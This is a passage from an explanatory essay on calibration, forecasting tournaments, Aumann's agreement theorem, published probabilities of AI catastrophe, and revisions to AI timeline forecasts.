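The study had no untrained comparison group, and all its test questions were about city populations, while the practice quizzes in the course covered general knowledge. Still, it directly tested Galef's type of question after more practice than she recommends, and its results are evidence against promising most people that they will become "very well calibrated". *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a more encouraging result from an exploratory study in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training modestly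 reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores, with some sign that general training helped in a new domain.

### Training forecasters

The best evidence about forecasts of real events, as opposed to trivia with known answers, comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In the first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different kinds of training and to working alone or with others (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The volunteers forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. One group received about 45 minutes of training in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

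The training improved both calibration and resolution, and its benefits lasted through a tournament year of eight months or more. Among people working alone in the first year, forecasts made in a question's first week had an average Brier score of 0.22 without training and 0.20 with it. (Mellers and colleagues use an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are half of theirs.) By the last week, the scores were 0.155 and 0.145, so waiting for news helped much more than training did. But in the second year, trained teams' first-week forecasts were slightly worse than those of untrained teams.

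Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment over four years and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 12 percent, depending on the year. For a calibrated forecaster, a 10 percent improvement is roughly the difference between being right 72 percent and 76 percent of the time. They excluded anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer in a year, so the groups they compared were not exactly the randomly assigned ones. Forecasters who said they had used comparison cases and base rates were more accurate, although better forecasters may simply have been more inclined to use them. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference.

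Superforecasters scored far better than everyone else. In the second year, their first-week score was 0.125, slightly better than the last-week score of untrained people working alone. But the project had picked them for their records and put them in teams together. They also updated their forecasts more often, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.4 for other people working alone. Their lead therefore doesn't show how much an hour's training can improve forecasts.

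A single question is also weak evidence about a method. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the base rate, and sensibly lowered the figure as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes, and the trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone.

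### How precise to be

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to introduce a test of how much information vague language loses. The researchers took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project and rounded them to match common ways of speaking. An analyst who writes only "we judge that" effectively uses two levels, likely and unlikely. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence make three, and official lists of phrases such as "very likely" have seven.

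The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened Brier scores.

| Levels after rounding | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters | All forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15.0 | 48.6 | 562.0 | 31.4 |
| Three | 5.9 | 17.8 | 236.1 | 11.8 |
| Seven equal levels | 0.5 | 3.3 | 40.4 | 1.9 |

For most people, moving from two levels to seven recovers nearly all the accuracy lost by rounding. The percentage losses for superforecasters, a median of 10 percent at seven levels, look more dramatic than they are because their scores were already close to zero. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to something that doesn't happen and a rounding rule moves her to 7 percent, her score becomes about 50 times worse but rises only from 0.0001 to 0.005. Galef's five levels are equivalent to ten on the full scale from 0 to 100, which is precise enough for most beginners.

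Rounding can still cause errors when the figure goes into a further calculation. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of estimating famine risk in South Sudan. Rounding 12 percent to 10 makes every later figure that depends on it a sixth too low. Lewis would rather people gave the precise number and said how much they expect it to change with further work. Adding the expected change also answers the complaint that 95 percent after 20 draws from a jar of marbles looks the same as 95 percent after a million.

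The tournament studies used questions that soon had clear answers. Friedman and colleagues studied forecasts made, on average, 76 days before a question closed, and had no data on forecasts several years ahead. The forecasters were volunteers, mostly men with university degrees, who could see their scores. These studies don't show that training or fine distinctions between probabilities would help someone forecast an event 20 years away, when she would have no feedback to learn from in the meantime.

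### Stating uncertainty without losing influence

In *The Scout Mindset*, Galef argues that people can admit doubt without losing their audience, because listeners respond mostly to how self-assured a speaker seems rather than how sure she is of a claim. Galef advises speakers to state the uncertainty calmly, explain why nobody could be sure, and offer a plan anyway. Her best-known example is Jeff Bezos, who told early investors in Amazon that they had about a 70 percent chance of losing all their money. His example shows that a founder can say this and still raise funds. But Bezos is famous because Amazon succeeded, and his case doesn't show how many equally frank founders investors turned away.

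In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test the related worry that numbers mislead decision-makers. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer assessors. These results are some reason to give decision-makers numbers and to train the people who produce them. They do not settle whether an adviser who says "70 percent" keeps as much influence as a rival who sounds certain.

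Underconfidence is also a problem. Kelly and Mandel point out that intelligence analysts may weaken their judgments to avoid blame, and that an underconfident forecast gives a decision-maker less to act on than the evidence allows.

### Aumann's theorem

If two people state their credences honestly and the numbers differ, each has learned something about what the other knows. Galef discussed how far this should move them with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in episode 143 of her podcast, *Scott Aaronson on "The theorem that proves rationalists can't disagree"* (2015). The theorem, which Robert Aumann published in 1976, is that if two people start with the same priors and update by Bayes' rule, and their current credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because each person must know the other's credence, know that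 the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) gives the example of a stranger who is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. You learn the stranger's sex, and a friend learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, you are certain that she is a woman, while your friend's credence is 50 percent. The theorem allows this because your friend doesn't yet know your credence. Once you announce it, your friend will be certain too.

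To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that Alice's credence is 70 percent and Bob's is 40 percent. Consider all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. Alice's private information divides these into groups, and her credence must be 70 percent in every group, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability under the shared prior, averaged over all the groups, is therefore 70 percent. The same argument for Bob gives 40 percent. But both averages use the same prior and cover the same situations, so the two figures cannot differ.

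Two perfectly rational people would also often swap sides during an argument, and neither could predict the direction of their next disagreement. If Alice expected Bob's next statement to raise her credence, she should raise it now. Aaronson has seen mathematicians argue this way at a blackboard, but political arguments look more like haggling, with each side giving up a little ground.

People may disagree because they are not perfectly rational or honest, or at least cannot be sure that others are. Aaronson once thought that lack of time also explained disagreement, since nobody can share a lifetime of experience in one conversation. He then proved that two ideal reasoners can reach agreement by exchanging only their credences. The number of messages they need depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, not on how much they know. Halving the difference they will tolerate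 between their credences roughly quadruples the upper bound on that number.

The assumption of shared priors is easier to reject. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson defend it, arguing that being born as yourself is just one more fact to update on, so people who reasoned back far enough would find they had the same prior. Aaronson takes this seriously as an ideal and suggests asking whether you would still hold an opinion if you had been born as someone else. But Bayes' rule doesn't require anyone to adopt a shared prior.

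Two honest people with different priors can see the same evidence, update correctly, know each other's credences and still disagree. Suppose one starts at 50 percent and the other at 10, and they receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The first moves to 90 percent and the second to 50. Without more evidence, they will stay 40 points apart, however long they argue. Two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring them to 99.9 and 98.8 percent.

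## Probabilities for AI catastrophe and AI timelines

Published estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1 percent to 99.99 percent. Different priors explain part of this gap, and people who state a p(doom) are also often answering different questions.

### What a bare p(doom) leaves open

"Doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A future in which AI systems govern and people live comfortably would count as doom only if the word covers loss of control.

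Many people also give a p(doom) without a date. In *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one contributor describes people who doubt that current language models will lead to human-level AI but expect such AI to be hard to control. Such people may have a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

Some people's figures assume that somebody builds advanced AI, and others' don't. If we ignore disasters involving weaker systems, the two are related like this:

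p(doom) = p(advanced AI is built) × p(doom if it is built)

Suppose Ann has a credence of 80 percent that advanced AI will exist by 2100, and 25 percent that it would then cause a catastrophe. Ben's credences are 25 and 80 percent. Both have a p(doom) of 20 percent, but Ann thinks advanced AI will probably arrive and turn out well, while Ben thinks it probably won't arrive and would probably be a disaster if it did. The single figure doesn't show this difference, or whether they disagree about how governments will respond to the danger.

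In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed some well-known estimates, without dates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99 percent, Elon Musk around 20 percent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20 percent. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a more specific estimate from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent.

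An estimate can also change meaning as people repeat it. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 10 to 25 percent chance of "a catastrophic outcome". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to him a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a much more specific claim.

In the 2021 Rationally Speaking Podcast episode *Humanity on the precipice (Toby Ord)*, Galef and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discussed how to estimate such probabilities. Ord studies existential catastrophes, which would cut short humanity's future, and the estimates in his book *The Precipice* cover roughly the next century.

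### A tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided some of this confusion by asking everyone the same dated questions. From June to October 2022, the tournament, which Tetlock helped organize, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind, although they don't think its figures should guide policy (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

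Few people changed their minds, even though they had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others. The median superforecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach the experts' median. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12 percent. Closing that gap would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

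By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts. The experts were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

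The experts were less wrong about AI, but that is limited support for their higher extinction figure. All four AI results arose because AI advanced faster than almost anyone expected, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. They are also evidence about how soon advanced AI might arrive, not about what would happen afterwards. Across all participants, the institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

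The institute has since asked a newer panel of experts for the probability of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10 percent of humanity. In May and June 2026, the panel put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The institute also began collecting forecasts from four leading AI models. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, with a median of 6 percent. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050.

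| Whose estimate | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | "Doom" | No date | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 (median) | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |

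The outcomes differ, so the last two rows can't be compared directly with the rows on extinction. A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity must be at least as probable as one that kills everyone.

### Whether such figures should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability alone doesn't provide one. If someone announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for the evidence. A forecaster could point to past cases, a theory or a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

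Car insurers can estimate the probability of an accident from records of many similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but we can't tell from any of these how likely we are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can also support an estimate, as it does for asteroids. Scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

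People can trust a forecaster who has a track record without following her reasoning. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scores hardly penalize forecasters for exaggerating small risks. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to an event with a true chance of one in a million worsens her Brier score on that forecast by only 0.0001. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores who was better.

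Checking calibration at the 1 percent level would be much faster than comparing overall scores. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that is good evidence that her probabilities are too high, because if they were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no events. The more serious problem is that nobody knows whether good calibration on ordinary rare events carries over to forecasts of human extinction.

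Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof.

They don't object to extinction forecasts in academic work or private decisions, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments. For extinction risk, they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk, but that is also a probability judgment about something without precedent. A reader commented under their essay that if the risk is uncertain, policies should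 also have to be good if the risk turns out to be high.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to one-off events. He argues that the alternative is to use vaguer words. "Very unlikely" describes both reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the two are not equally unlikely. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much someone knows, since you can ask them how much evidence they have. A credence of 50 percent suits both a fair coin and Buchak's weighted one.

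Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance that it will destroy the world at 50 percent. People find this absurd because they do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The 50 percent figure is questionable, since someone just as ignorant could list three possibilities (extinction, a smaller catastrophe and neither) and give each a third. But his argument for using numbers doesn't depend on that figure.

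Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about one-off events, but they object to basing public policy on numbers with so little support. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulation would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The regulation is worth the money if that chance is above 1 percent, so a policymaker with a credence of 3 percent should adopt it and one with a credence of 0.38 percent should not. Refusing to give a number doesn't help, because a policymaker must still decide whether to regulate. If a different measure achieved the same reduction for $1 billion, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.02 percent, and both policymakers should adopt it. This is close to the kind of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, but policymakers need a range of probabilities to identify it.

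The policymaker also needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk. Comparing p(doom) with and without the policy may not show this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. Voters might choose Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy could be more probable given a Democratic win even if the win didn't cause it. Similarly, governments might regulate AI strictly only after a frightening accident. Catastrophe could then be more probable in futures with strict regulation, even if the regulation made people safer.

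### Belief and plausibility

A probability of 25 percent can rest on a lot of evidence or on almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to show the difference. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side in six has a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

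Lohn describes an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N), and her ignorance (I), written as [C, N, I]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C/(C + N). An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] has no ignorance, so all three measures are 25 percent. An expert with hardly any evidence either way, at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], also has a probability of 25 percent, but her Belief is 0.1 percent and her Plausibility is 99.7 percent.

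These numbers can also help show where people disagree. Lohn gives the concerned group's probability of catastrophe as 25 percent and the skeptical group's as 0.1 percent. The groups could still have the same Belief in catastrophe if the concerned were at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the skeptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they didn't know. The groups' stated reasons suggest their Beliefs did differ, because the concerned pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

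The expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a probability of 25 percent only because Lohn's formula divides her ignorance in the same ratio as her tiny amount of evidence. If the formula divided her ignorance evenly, her probability would be almost 50 percent.

Combining experts' views is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 4.2 percent under one standard rule and 3 percent under another. Lohn admits that the methods can give strange results, that none is always best, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". Experts may also estimate Beliefs less accurately than probabilities, which they have practiced more.

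He recommends only that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against a catastrophe. Alexander could agree, since he thinks people should ask how much a forecaster knows. But someone deciding on the $50 billion regulation would still need to judge whether the chance is above 1 percent, and she couldn't do that from a range of 0.1 to 99.7 percent.

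### AI timelines

A person's p(doom) for a given date depends partly on when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Suppose Ann's credence that it will exist by 2035 rises from 40 to 80 percent, and she still thinks it would have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. Her probability of a catastrophe by about 2035 should then rise from 10 to 20 percent.

People often give their timeline as a single year, which leaves out how likely they think other years are. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030, and less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it won't arrive that year. Her median, the date by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived, is in 2030. If 2027 passes without it, her median should move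 beyond 2030 even if she has learned nothing else.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. That was close to the authors' most likely year, but Daniel Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was then 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for exaggerating the change in its forecasts by comparing the old most likely year with a newer median. Kokotajlo's median has moved in both directions, from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 by January 2026. In April 2026, the group's forecasts moved earlier again.

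In August the group reported little further change. Then METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

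Kokotajlo and the other forecasters had been predicting when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

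In one method, they kept only the futures simulated by their model that had a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule by discarding the futures that the evidence rules out. The median date for replacing researchers in the remaining futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

This is a good example of updating in public, because readers can see the old forecast, the new evidence and the new forecast. But the evidence is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as in the past, and a figure near 1.3 would justify a much smaller change. The model also did not predict the speed-up, which is a reason to trust it less, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine what had gone wrong.

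Unlike extinction forecasts, timelines can be partly scored before the final event, because forecasters also predict steps along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent.

Most other forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December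 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI, to one such problem. Alexander reports that earlier that summer, top forecasters had given AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one that year.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the slower progress of earlier years. Todd says he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and AI stayed on the faster one. But many of the misses have this same cause, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so a forecaster who correctly predicts test scores could still be wrong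 about when AI will transform the economy.
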